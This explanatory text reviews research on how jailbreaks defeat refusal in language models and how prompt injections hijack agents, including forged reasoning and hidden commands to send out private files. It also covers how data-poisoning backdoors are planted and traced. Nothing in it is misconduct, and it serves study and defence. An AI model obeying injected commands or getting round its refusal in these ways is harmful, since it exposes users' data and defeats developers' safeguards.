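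Activation patching tests whether part of a model's internal state affects its output. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save part of its state, and paste that part into a run on another prompt. If the output changes, the pasted part caused the change. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the first measures refusal. Pasting in all of another state, (−1, 7), changes both numbers, while patching only along the refusal direction gives (−1, 4). Researchers can also change the first number without a second prompt. Steering adds a chosen amount to it, giving, say, (5, 4), and removing the refusal direction sets it to zero, giving (0, 4).

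In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues identified a refusal direction by taking the difference between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

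*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) later supported the finding. Steering eight models along their own refusal directions raised refusals by 4 to 39 percentage points. Steering half as strongly always had a smaller effect, and equally strong steering along random directions changed refusals by at most two points. But *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) complicates the finding by splitting a Gemma model's refusal direction into parts that change the vocabulary of its refusals while it still refuses more than 80% of the time. Refusal therefore probably consists of several related directions, even if one of them is enough to switch it on or off.

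### Does the model stop registering harm?

Ball and colleagues argue that effective jailbreaks make a request look less harmful inside the model. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a given model, they recorded the internal state at the last token of the instruction, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference:

jailbreak vector = average of (*h* with jailbreak − *h* without).

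They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the average similarity between jailbreak types ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to the rest. One came from translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, and the other represented happiness.

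Next they subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. This blocked many of them, and a Qwen model went back to refusing consistently. Even the vector from strings of meaningless characters worked against jailbreaks written in plain English. A random vector of the same length had much less effect. Refusals also returned in similar tests on three Llama models, which resist most of these jailbreaks.

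The jailbreaks appear to have something in common, and hiding harm could be part of it. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions, and in three of the four easily jailbroken models, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from it. However, the jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness reading most were not clearly the most successful. Removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors also barely reduced their similarity to one another, so most of what they share must be something else.

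The restored refusals are also weaker evidence than they look. Steering can make a model refuse even a harmless request, so strong steering towards refusal might block a jailbreak that had worked in a different way. Comparison with a random vector does not rule this out.

Another problem with any harmfulness direction built from such pairs is that it could reflect harm, refusal or both, because models refuse the harmful questions and answer the harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The model's internal states grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and mainly by refusal at the end of the fixed text that follows every request in a chat.

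To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a request and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether carrying out the request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not. If both directions represented harmfulness, both should have changed the answer.

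The test shows convincingly that the directions differ, but it is less clear that steering towards refusal left the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a natural start to a refusal. When a reader asked online what would happen without the two fixed answers, Zhao and colleagues replied that the results could be mixed, with the model sometimes refusing instead of answering the question.

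They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still largely recognises the request as harmful. These jailbreaks need a different repair from those that disguise the request. The developer would have to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, because teaching the model to recognise more kinds of harm would not help much if it already recognises this one.

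According to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues object that this analysis covered one model and two types of jailbreak. The two accounts may describe different attacks. *HARC* (2026) plots jailbreaks on axes of harmfulness and refusal, and finds that different classes of attack fall in different regions, some suppressing the harmfulness direction and some the refusal direction.

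Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, put the second kind of attack into mathematics. Let *g* be the change to the input that most strongly moves the model from refusing to answering. They subtract the part of *g* that would also alter the model's reading of harm:

escape direction = *g* − (part of *g* that changes the reading of harm).

If *g* is (3, 2), and only the first number affects the reading of harm, the escape direction is (0, 2). An attacker who moves the input that way weakens the refusal while the request still reads as harmful. In an ideal model the escape direction would be zero everywhere, because refusal would depend only on harm. Chen, Liu and Cao prove that parts of the standard architecture make it nonzero almost everywhere, unless special conditions hold or other parts of the network cancel it out. Cancelling it may compete with useful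 behaviour. The proof assumes that the reading of harm depends on a well-defined set of directions near each input, which nobody has established for a full-size model.

### One cause or many?

Jailbreaks seem to work in different ways. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), Kirch and colleagues gathered 10,800 jailbreak attempts by 35 methods and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using only the internal states of the prompt tokens. The probes were accurate on methods they had trained on but did poorly on methods they had not seen. If every jailbreak worked the same way, probes trained on some methods should also have been accurate on the rest.

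This is evidence against a single cause, but a probe can take shortcuts like any other classifier. Because some methods succeed far more often than others, a probe could score well by recognising the method, just as the pneumonia detectors scored well by recognising the hospital. It would then fail on a new method even if all 35 methods worked through the same mechanism.

Kirch and colleagues used their nonlinear probes, which can detect patterns more complicated than a single direction, to guide small changes to the internal state of Gemma-7B-IT. These changes jailbroke the model more reliably than 34 of the 35 methods. This is partial evidence that the probes learned more than how to tell the methods apart, because that alone would be unlikely to produce such effective changes.

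Kirch and colleagues read the model's states across the prompt, while the similar jailbreak vectors that Ball's team found come from the prompt's last token. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. Jailbreaks may start out differently and converge shortly before the model answers. If so, a defence at the point of convergence would cover many attacks, but it would do little to explain what in the prompt made any one of them succeed.

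### How LOCA explains one success

Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA (local, causal explanations) to explain why a single jailbreak worked. LOCA compares the jailbreak with the plain request that the same model refused and looks for a small set of internal changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak too.

Patching usually requires prompts with the same structure, but a plain request might have 12 tokens and its jailbreak 600. LOCA matches their lengths by repeating the state of each token in the plain request, here 50 times. If the jailbreak is shorter, LOCA skips tokens instead. The fixed text after each request is identical in both prompts, so those tokens match one to one.

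LOCA then needs a measure of how far the model is from refusing. It takes the model's probabilities for the first token of the response, *p*ₒ for the original request and *p*ⱼ for the jailbreak, and calculates

KL(*p*ₒ ‖ *p*ⱼ) = sum over tokens of *p*ₒ × ln(*p*ₒ ÷ *p*ⱼ).

If the original request leads to "I" (as in "I can't help") 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the jailbreak reverses those figures, the result is 1.76. Identical probabilities give 0.

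A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate directions, and each can apply at any token. Trying every combination would take far too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of patching token *i* along direction *v*:

*d*(*i*, *v*) = [∇KL(*p*ₒ ‖ *p*ⱼ) · *v*] × [(*h*ₒ − *h*ⱼ) · *v*].

Here *h*ⱼ is the jailbreak's state at token *i*, and *h*ₒ is the state of the matching token in the refused request. The first bracket is the slope, or how fast KL rises as *h*ⱼ moves along *v*. The second is how far the patch would move *h*ⱼ in that direction. Suppose one patch has a slope of 0.5 and a distance of −2, and another has a slope of −0.3 and a distance of 1.5. The estimated changes in KL are −1.0 and −0.45, so LOCA picks the first patch, which should lower KL more.

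It makes that patch, replacing the jailbreak's value along *v* and leaving the rest of the state alone:

new *h*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ − (*h*ⱼ · *v*)*v* + (*h*ₒ · *v*)*v*,

where *v* has length 1. Then it reruns the model, recalculates every estimate, and patches again until the refusal returns.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took six to eight patches on average in the early layers. Gemma and Qwen models needed roughly nine to twelve, and LOCA restored the refusal reliably only from deeper layers. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task usually failed even after 20 patches. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose every patch at the start, and LOCA did worse when the researchers altered it to work in these ways. Recalculating matters because patches interact. After one patch has restored part of the refusal, another that looked useful may add nothing.

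The chosen tokens also give some evidence of where a refusal forms. In the early layers of the Llama model, LOCA mostly patched tokens in the user's own text. By the middle layers, it tended to patch punctuation and the fixed text after the request. This is consistent with the idea that information is spread across the prompt at first and gathers near its end before the model answers.

### A good explanation and a poor one for the same prompt

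Kumar and Ahuja examined a role-play jailbreak that got the Llama model to explain how to buy firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 were enough to undo it. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, which cut KL divergence to 0.77. The other weakened a feature that is active after requests for computer code, which cut KL divergence to 0.04 and brought the refusal back. The jailbreak had muted a signal of harm and made the request resemble a programming task, which makes sense because the role play described a special mode for software developers.

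At layer 3, LOCA needed five patches, and they are much harder to interpret. The first feature was active on generic text with no clear pattern. Others were active on text about newsletters and website cookies, or on full stops in descriptions of chemical companies. The last patch strengthened a feature that is active after harmless questions. This should have made a refusal less likely, but the refusal returned, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread the feature. A developer could act on the layer 11 explanation, for instance by adding refusals of harmful requests in a programming setting to the training data, but the layer 3 explanation doesn't suggest a similar fix.

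Another weakness is that LOCA uses the first token as a proxy for refusal. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the responses to the refused request and the successful jailbreak began with the same word. One jailbreak produced a polite refusal followed by a second, harmful answer. In such a case, LOCA has almost nothing to repair and scores the refusal as restored. (Safety training may also act mainly on the first few tokens, which a later section discusses.) As a check, Kumar and Ahuja had an automated judge read the full responses to 50 of the Llama jailbreaks after 20 patches. LOCA still stopped more of them than either earlier method.

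Pairing the tokens of the two requests at random worked about as well as matching them, which the researchers find counterintuitive. They suspect that most tokens of a refused request carry much the same safety-related information. If so, a patch may only add a general signal to refuse, and does not restore what a particular word would have contributed without the jailbreak.

A tester can check whether the patches undo something specific to the harmful request by applying them to a harmless request in the same role-play wrapping. If the model still answers, they probably do. If it refuses, the patches would have blocked nearly any request. The set of patches may also not be the smallest possible, because LOCA picks them one at a time and can miss two that only work together.

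### Following the whole response

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, looks beyond the first token. It covers five models and seven kinds of jailbreak, and links two measurements that researchers had mostly made separately: how harmful a model's internal state looks, and which parts of the network produce a refusal.

For the first, they trained probes at every layer on safe and harmful prompts. They then translated each probe's direction into the model's vocabulary to find a word typical of refusing, such as "Sorry", and one typical of agreeing, such as "Sure". Every component of the network got a refusal score:

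refusal score = push towards the refusing word − push towards the agreeing word.

The components that score highest on harmful prompts matter most for refusals, and a similar calculation on safe prompts finds those that matter most for agreement.

Jailbreaks weakened the refusing components and strengthened the agreeing ones, while the model's internal state moved towards the region of safe prompts. He and colleagues tracked both measurements at each token of the response and found that they rose and fell together. Such tracking could help with a response that begins as a refusal and turns harmful later, since a tester can see at which token the refusing components weakened.

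*JailbreakScope* thus adds a location and a timeline to the account in which the model stops representing the prompt as harmful. It does not settle the dispute with Zhao's team, because its probes were trained on prompts that differed both in harmfulness and in whether the model refused them. The correlation also does not show whether the change in the internal state disabled the components that produce refusals or those components changed the state.

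### Four successes in thirty attempts

An attribution graph tries to show the whole route from prompt to answer. Each node is an internal feature, and each link shows how strongly one feature influenced another. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, drew such graphs for Llama-2-7B-chat and compared a harmless prompt with an attack. They multiplied the links along a path to get its strength and measured how much the 20 strongest paths changed:

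rerouting = average of |strength under attack − strength without| ÷ strength without.

A path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If the attack lowers the second link to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05 and the rerouting is 0.75.

Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Rerouting correlated with success at *r* = 0.461, with a 95% interval from 0.189 to 0.722, so it could account for anywhere from 4% to 52% of the variation in success (the squares of those limits). In Wagle and colleagues' table, the intervals for two of the other three measures also exclude zero (0.010 to 0.483 and −0.227 to −0.003), although they state that only rerouting's does. Neither of those two measures was significant in the ordinary tests (*p* = 0.264 and 0.503). Since the two standard methods disagree, four successes are probably too few for either to be reliable.

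The type of attack could also explain the correlation. Every attack that openly told the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona failed. All four successes moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Among the 11 attacks that used this topic shift, a rerouting score of 0.8 perfectly separated successes from failures, but the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the results.

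Each attack was paired with a harmless prompt, so some of the rerouting may reflect only the change of subject. LOCA avoids this by comparing two versions of the same harmful request.

Wagle and colleagues tested for a cause by switching off the three features that had grown most in each of four successful attacks. The model still did not refuse in any of them. They take this as a sign that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features. That may be true, but even if switching off features stopped half of all jailbreaks, it would fail on all four about 6% of the time. The three features also made up only about 15% of the new activity.

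A rerun with 500 more pairs produced 42 successful attacks, but it provides no evidence for or against rerouting. The harmless and harmful prompts in the new pairs were on unrelated topics, so their graphs shared almost no nodes and the rerouting score was exactly zero for all 500 pairs. At the original success rate, collecting even 50 usable successes would take about 375 attempts with properly matched prompts.

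## Why do language models obey instructions hidden in documents?

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do something it should refuse no matter who asks, whereas a prompt injection often contains an ordinary request. "Send this file to the following address" is a reasonable request from a user, but an attack if it appears in a web page the user wanted summarised. The model can't tell these two cases apart by checking the request for harm, so it has to work out who is giving the instruction.

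### One stream of text, five kinds of speaker

A language model reads everything as a single stream of tokens, even though a chat looks like a series of separate messages. The stream includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and any web page it has just opened. Software inserts tags to mark the source of each part. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five roles, which are supposed to carry different levels of authority.

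| Role | Source of the text | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer | Follow it, even over the user |
| User | The person chatting | Follow it within the developer's rules |
| Reasoning | The model's private working | Trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's visible answers | Continue from it |
| Tool | Web pages, files, program output | Use it as information, never obey it |

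Providers add the tags themselves and neutralise any that a user types, so the tags are the one sign of a text's source that an attacker normally can't fake.

A model can resist an instruction in a web page in two ways. It can ignore the instruction because it came from a tool, regardless of how it is worded, or it can recognise a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a password file, and refuse it regardless of who sent it. The second method fails against attacks that look new and blocks users who have a good reason to upload the file.

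### Training that teaches shortcuts

Most benchmarks can't show which of the two a model is doing, because the attack always sits in the untrusted role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the same sentence in two roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it which roles take priority. Each test had a system prompt with a restriction, such as no specific investment advice, and a user request that broke it. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore the restriction, either in the user message or in the system prompt. The sentence should change the model's response only when it is in the system prompt, because it then comes from the developer, who is entitled to lift the restriction.

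Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had made the model less sensitive to roles, yet the model would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark that tested only the user's version.

To see what such training does teach, they trained the open model Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which it had to treat the user's text as data. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its outputs hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain types of task wherever they appeared. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of one set of attacks, up from 33%.

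The retrained model used a different shortcut, treating whatever came nearest the start of the text as the instruction. In one test, putting a few bland sentences before the real instruction cut the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Inserting meaningless tokens, or changing only the position numbers the model uses to track word order, also weakened the instruction's effect, so distance from the start was the cause. Wang and colleagues expect that developers who patch such shortcuts one by one will keep finding more. They prefer to strengthen the signals that mark a role, which a later section covers.

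### Which role does the model assign?

These tests don't show whether a model misidentifies who is speaking or identifies the speaker correctly and obeys anyway. Ye and colleagues investigated this with role probes, which read a token's role from the model's internal state.

To train the probe, the researchers took neutral passages of web text and wrapped a copy of each in every role tag. The words were identical in all the copies, so the probe could only learn how the tag itself changes the model's internal state. In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag nearly always sounds like a user and text under a reasoning tag sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on them could score well by picking up style alone. For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role, and the probability of "reasoning" is the token's reasoning score.

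They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation under a user tag. Sounding like reasoning evidently has much the same effect on the model's internal state as a reasoning tag, and style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

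A larger test on 200 conversations and four open models gave a similar result to the single chat about tomatoes. When text written by users carried a tool tag, it still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool text. For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start scored close to 100% as system text, while a real system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. The same position shortcut therefore appears in a model that Wang's team had not trained.

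### Rewording an attack

If a model relies on any text that sounds like its own reasoning, an attacker can exploit this by putting such text in a user message or a web page. Ye and colleagues' attacks of this kind succeeded about 60% of the time against six OpenAI models that complied with at most 4% of plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

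In a causal test, another language model reworded each attack, keeping its argument but removing the style of the target's reasoning. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the attack text's average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%.

But besides changing the style, rewording may alter the text's length, make it sound less certain or weaken its argument. Partial rewordings suggest that rewriting alone doesn't break the attack. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the pronouns left success at 58%, while changing only the sentence structure cut it to 26%. The reasoning score also fell much further in the second case. Style might still affect the answer in some way unrelated to roles, however.

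The experiment on agents, which are models that can use tools, gives cleaner evidence because it kept the hidden command the same and varied only the text around it, in 212 ways. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise web pages containing the command, which was to send out a private file. The experiment measured how strongly the command's tokens registered as user text. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the lowest band of this score to 70% in the highest.

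Some of the surrounding texts claimed that the command came from a particular role, and such claims might persuade a model whatever the probe measured. A regression that allowed for the claimed role gave

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + adjustment for the claimed role.

With no adjustment, a user score of 0 corresponds to a 10% chance of success, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 70% chance. The score therefore predicts success even among texts that claim the same role.

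### A lever or a thermometer?

In a 2026 replication, Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, asked whether the role signal makes the model obey or merely accompanies something else that does. Mogford compared the second possibility to a thermometer, which predicts who is ill even though cooling it cures nobody. The replication used gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful questions, and reproduced the direction of the main effects.

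Mogford then steered the model's internal state along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. This barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Steering along a direction chosen specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones also had little effect, so the test was probably too weak to show whether the reasoning direction causes attacks to succeed or only correlates with success. Mogford also tried activation patching, replacing the internal states of the attack text with those of its reworded version. This cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much, so patching didn't isolate a cause either.

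Two other observations made Mogford lean towards the thermometer explanation, though they didn't settle the matter. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded attacks lay outside the directions the probe reads, and among attacks of the same style, the reasoning score no longer predicted success.

Charles Ye (charlescye online) replied that the probe measures a consequence of the model's role judgement, so steering along the probe's direction would not necessarily change behaviour. He conceded that rewording changes many things at once, and based the causal claim on the agent experiment. He argues that any hidden factor behind that result would have to respond to both real tags and claims about roles, and influence obedience, so it would be role perception or a part of it.

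That argument is reasonable, but it assumes the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role. Some versions of that text may also have made the command stand out more in a long page. If so, the user score and the success rate could rise together for partly separate reasons.

Stronger evidence for a lever comes from a different model. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a direction in Qwen-2.5-7B that separates commands the user wants carried out from commands that are only data. Where a state *h* went further along this direction *d* than it does on harmless prompts, they pushed it back:

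new *h* = *h* − *λ* × (excess along *d*) × *d*.

In a controlled set of attacks, this cut the success rate from 46% to 26% without lowering accuracy on harmless tasks. They used *λ* = 32, far beyond the normal level, but if the attacks had failed because of general damage to the model, accuracy on harmless tasks would probably have dropped too. They also found that edits in earlier layers never changed which tool the model chose, even though a probe could already read the role there. The same kind of edit in later layers changed 82% to 98% of choices. A steering test can therefore fail only because it edits the wrong layers.

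### Models that notice the attack and still obey

Mistaken roles can't be the whole explanation. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On unfamiliar tasks, attacks and agent instructions, the probes reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98. The hidden states therefore contained information about the injection, but the models did not reliably act on it. In 47% of 634 Qwen3-8B turns that the probe flagged, the model's reasoning mentioned the risk, but the model still took no defensive action.

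The two findings are compatible, because a model's internal state can indicate that something suspicious has arrived while still representing the command as user text. But a model that names the risk and follows the command anyway has a different fault, similar to that of the jailbroken models that recognised a request as harmful and answered it. When Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe fired, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. This repair connects the warning signal to the model's behaviour. It presumably also benefits from models' reliance on their own reasoning, which the forged reasoning exploited.

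In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared both kinds of signal on two newer open models. They measured how well each signal separated injected prompts from harmless ones, counting successful and failed attacks separately.

| Signal (AUC) | Qwen3.6: successful | Qwen3.6: failed | Gemma 4: successful | Gemma 4: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text resembles system text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
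| Prompt contains an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The pattern fits the two ways of resisting. Attacks tend to fail when the model's state clearly marks them as injections and to succeed when they register as privileged text. However, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that presented the command as authoritative, which could raise the role score directly. These replacements made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen, so the Qwen result is more convincing.

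### Closed models and newer ones

Role probes need access to a model's internal state, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models. The rise from 2% to 70% was measured only on gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to hijack. Ordinary injections succeeded against it 26% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the other models they tested. The relationship may be weaker in a model that recognises more attacks.

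The evidence for closed models comes from their behaviour. Rewording the forged reasoning sharply reduced its success on every model, open or closed. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 adopted supplied text 95.6% of the time when a plain-text label called it an instruction and 11.4% when the label called it an example. This shows that a closed model can give great weight to a label anyone could type, though the study wasn't about attacks.

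In an account updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that newer closed models mostly block the forged reasoning. They think the models do this by treating their own reasoning as suspect rather than by reading the tags correctly. They also cite a May 2026 test in which automated injections still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

Their explanation for the improvement rests on informal observation and is hard to test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models can tell their own earlier text from text that someone else inserted. It warns that a model may reject inserted text only because the content is harmful, without noticing that the text isn't its own, so a fair test would use harmless insertions.

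The defence may make a model harder to hijack by stopping it from automatically acting on its reasoning. But if Ye is right, it also makes the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model will do, and testers often start with that reasoning when they want to know why an attack worked.

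## How is a failure traced to manipulated training data?

The legal footer that misled filter A and the source tag on the horse photographs were in the training data by accident. In data poisoning, an attacker plants the cue. The model learns it in the same way, but testers have a harder time finding it. An accidental cue often appears in ordinary test data too, where screening can catch it, while an attacker can choose a cue that no ordinary test contains. If a data supplier inserted the poisoned examples, deleting them won't help for long unless the developer also identifies the supplier.

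### Backdoors and correct-looking labels

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data, that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which an attacker adds a small red square to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and changes their labels to one chosen class. The trained model classifies ordinary photographs about as well as a model trained on clean data, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. But the attacker can add a red square to a new photograph to make the model assign it to the chosen class.

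Wrong labels can reveal this attack, because anyone who inspects the poisoned images will see horses labelled "dog". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the inputs, so every label stays correct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". A model trained on these images learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a photograph of something else made the model more likely to answer "cat".

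Some clean-label attacks have no trigger. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that make faint changes to correctly labelled training images so that the model later misclassifies one particular photograph, which the attacker never alters. A tester who searches for a trigger won't find one.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls Neural Cleanse the first method of reconstructing triggers. It needs only the finished model and some clean images, and it relies on how little of an image a trigger has to change. To make a normal model classify every photograph as a cat, an attacker would usually have to cover a large part of each picture, whereas a small patch is enough in a backdoored model.

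For each class, the method searches for one pattern *p* and one mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. It applies them to every image *x*:

altered *x* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*.

The search minimises

total size of *m* + loss when the target is the class under test,

and so finds roughly the smallest patch that sends every image to that class. The tester then compares the patches. Say a model has five classes, and their patches cover 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 10. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse uses these two numbers to check for an outlier. For the smallest patch, the anomaly score is

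|20 − 90| ÷ (1.48 × 10) = 4.7,

where 1.48 is a constant that makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. Scores above 2 normally count as suspicious. The first class is therefore probably the attacker's target, and its patch is an estimate of the trigger.

The method depends on the trigger being small and working on any image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that the search amounts to finding the smallest adversarial patch, so it misses triggers that are physical objects or meaningful parts of a scene. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), the method becomes less effective as triggers get larger, and a poorly recovered trigger is less useful for removing the backdoor. The computation required grows with the number of classes, since each one needs its own search.

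Shan and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to trace poison by looking for training images that activate the model much as the recovered patch does. With a yellow square as the trigger on CIFAR-10, 98.7% of the images it flagged were poisoned, and it found 96.6% of the poisoned images. When the trigger was a real pair of eyeglasses in photographs of faces, it found none of the poisoned images.

### Looking for examples that cluster apart

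A developer who still has the training data can search it directly. The model labels real dogs "dog" because of their ears and fur, and poisoned images "dog" because of the red square, so its internal states may differ even though its answer is the same. Activation clustering takes the internal states for all the training examples with one label, sorts them into groups and looks for a group that seems out of place. SpRAy similarly grouped attribution maps.

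A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction *v* in which the states of one class vary most. It gives each example the score

[(*h* − average *h*) · *v*]²,

where *h* is the example's state, and flags the highest scores. If the average state is (2, 1) and *v* is (1, 0), an ordinary dog at (3, 2) scores 1 and a poisoned image at (6, 1) scores 16.

On the yellow squares, Shan and colleagues measured 95.3% precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and 92.4% recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged). On a backdoor in a malware classifier, precision was 2.1% and recall was 15.1%. Poisoned examples don't have to form a separate group, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks designed to keep them from doing so. An unusual but harmless group, such as a rare breed of dog, might also stand out.

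### Estimating the influence of one example

Neither trigger recovery nor clustering starts from the failure that the developer wants to explain. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, do. They estimate how the loss on a failed case would change if one training example *z* counted slightly more in training. If *z* gets a small extra weight *ε*, then

change in loss on the failed case ÷ *ε* ≈ −*g*(failed) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

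Each *g* is a gradient, a list of how fast the loss on that example rises as each of the model's weights increases. Training on *z* moves the weights in the direction opposite to *g*(*z*). *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the move in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by *g*(failed) then converts the move into a change in loss on the failed example.

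Suppose a model has only two weights, and *H*⁻¹ divides a gradient's first number by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The failed case, with its correct label, has the gradient (1, −2).

- Example A has the gradient (−4, 2), which *H*⁻¹ turns into (−1, 2). Its influence is −[1 × (−1) + (−2) × 2] = 5.
- Example B has the gradient (2, −0.5), which becomes (0.5, −0.5). Its influence is −[1 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.5)] = −1.5.

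Giving A more weight makes the failure worse, so A may have contributed to it. B pushes the model towards the right answer. With 1,000 training examples, removing one is like setting *ε* to −1/1,000, so removing A would lower the loss by only about 0.005.

An attack usually depends on many poisoned examples together, and each one's contribution is small and hard to measure. Shan and colleagues think this is why influence functions did poorly on the yellow squares, with precision and recall below 69%. On a model trained on ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

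### Working back from one failure

Shan and colleagues' method evaluates training examples in groups. It starts from one misclassified input and the wrong label the model gave it, then removes clean data until only the poisoned data remains.

The method first estimates how the model would change if it forgot each training example. To do this, it calculates the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class the same probability for that example. Examples with similar gradients affect the model in similar ways, so the method groups the training examples into two clusters by gradient.

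Next, the method makes a copy of the model forget one of the clusters by training it to assign every label equal probability on that cluster and to give the usual labels on everything else. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, the failure did not depend on that cluster, so the method removes it and divides the remaining examples again. It stops when it can't remove any more.

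For the yellow squares, the original model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09, or about 91% confidence in that label. Forgetting a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence, because poison then made up more of the remaining data. Forgetting the poison raised the loss to 6.91, or 0.1% confidence. This gap is wide enough for the method to tolerate some error in its forgetting step.

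Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. In the CIFAR-10 test, 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. With 98.9% recall and 99.5% precision, the method would find about 4,945 of the poisoned images and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. It also worked on the eyeglasses attack (99.5% precision and 97.1% recall) and on the attacks without a trigger.

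The poisoned photographs that the method missed had little effect on the attack. When Shan and colleagues removed only those photographs from the eyeglasses dataset, the attack's success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

They also tried to evade their own method, for example by making the poison's effect on the model resemble that of innocent data. In one such test, precision fell only to 95.9%, while the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 28.3%. When they increased the resemblance further, the attack failed completely. This makes sense because the method groups examples by their effect on the model, and poison needs an unusual effect to work.

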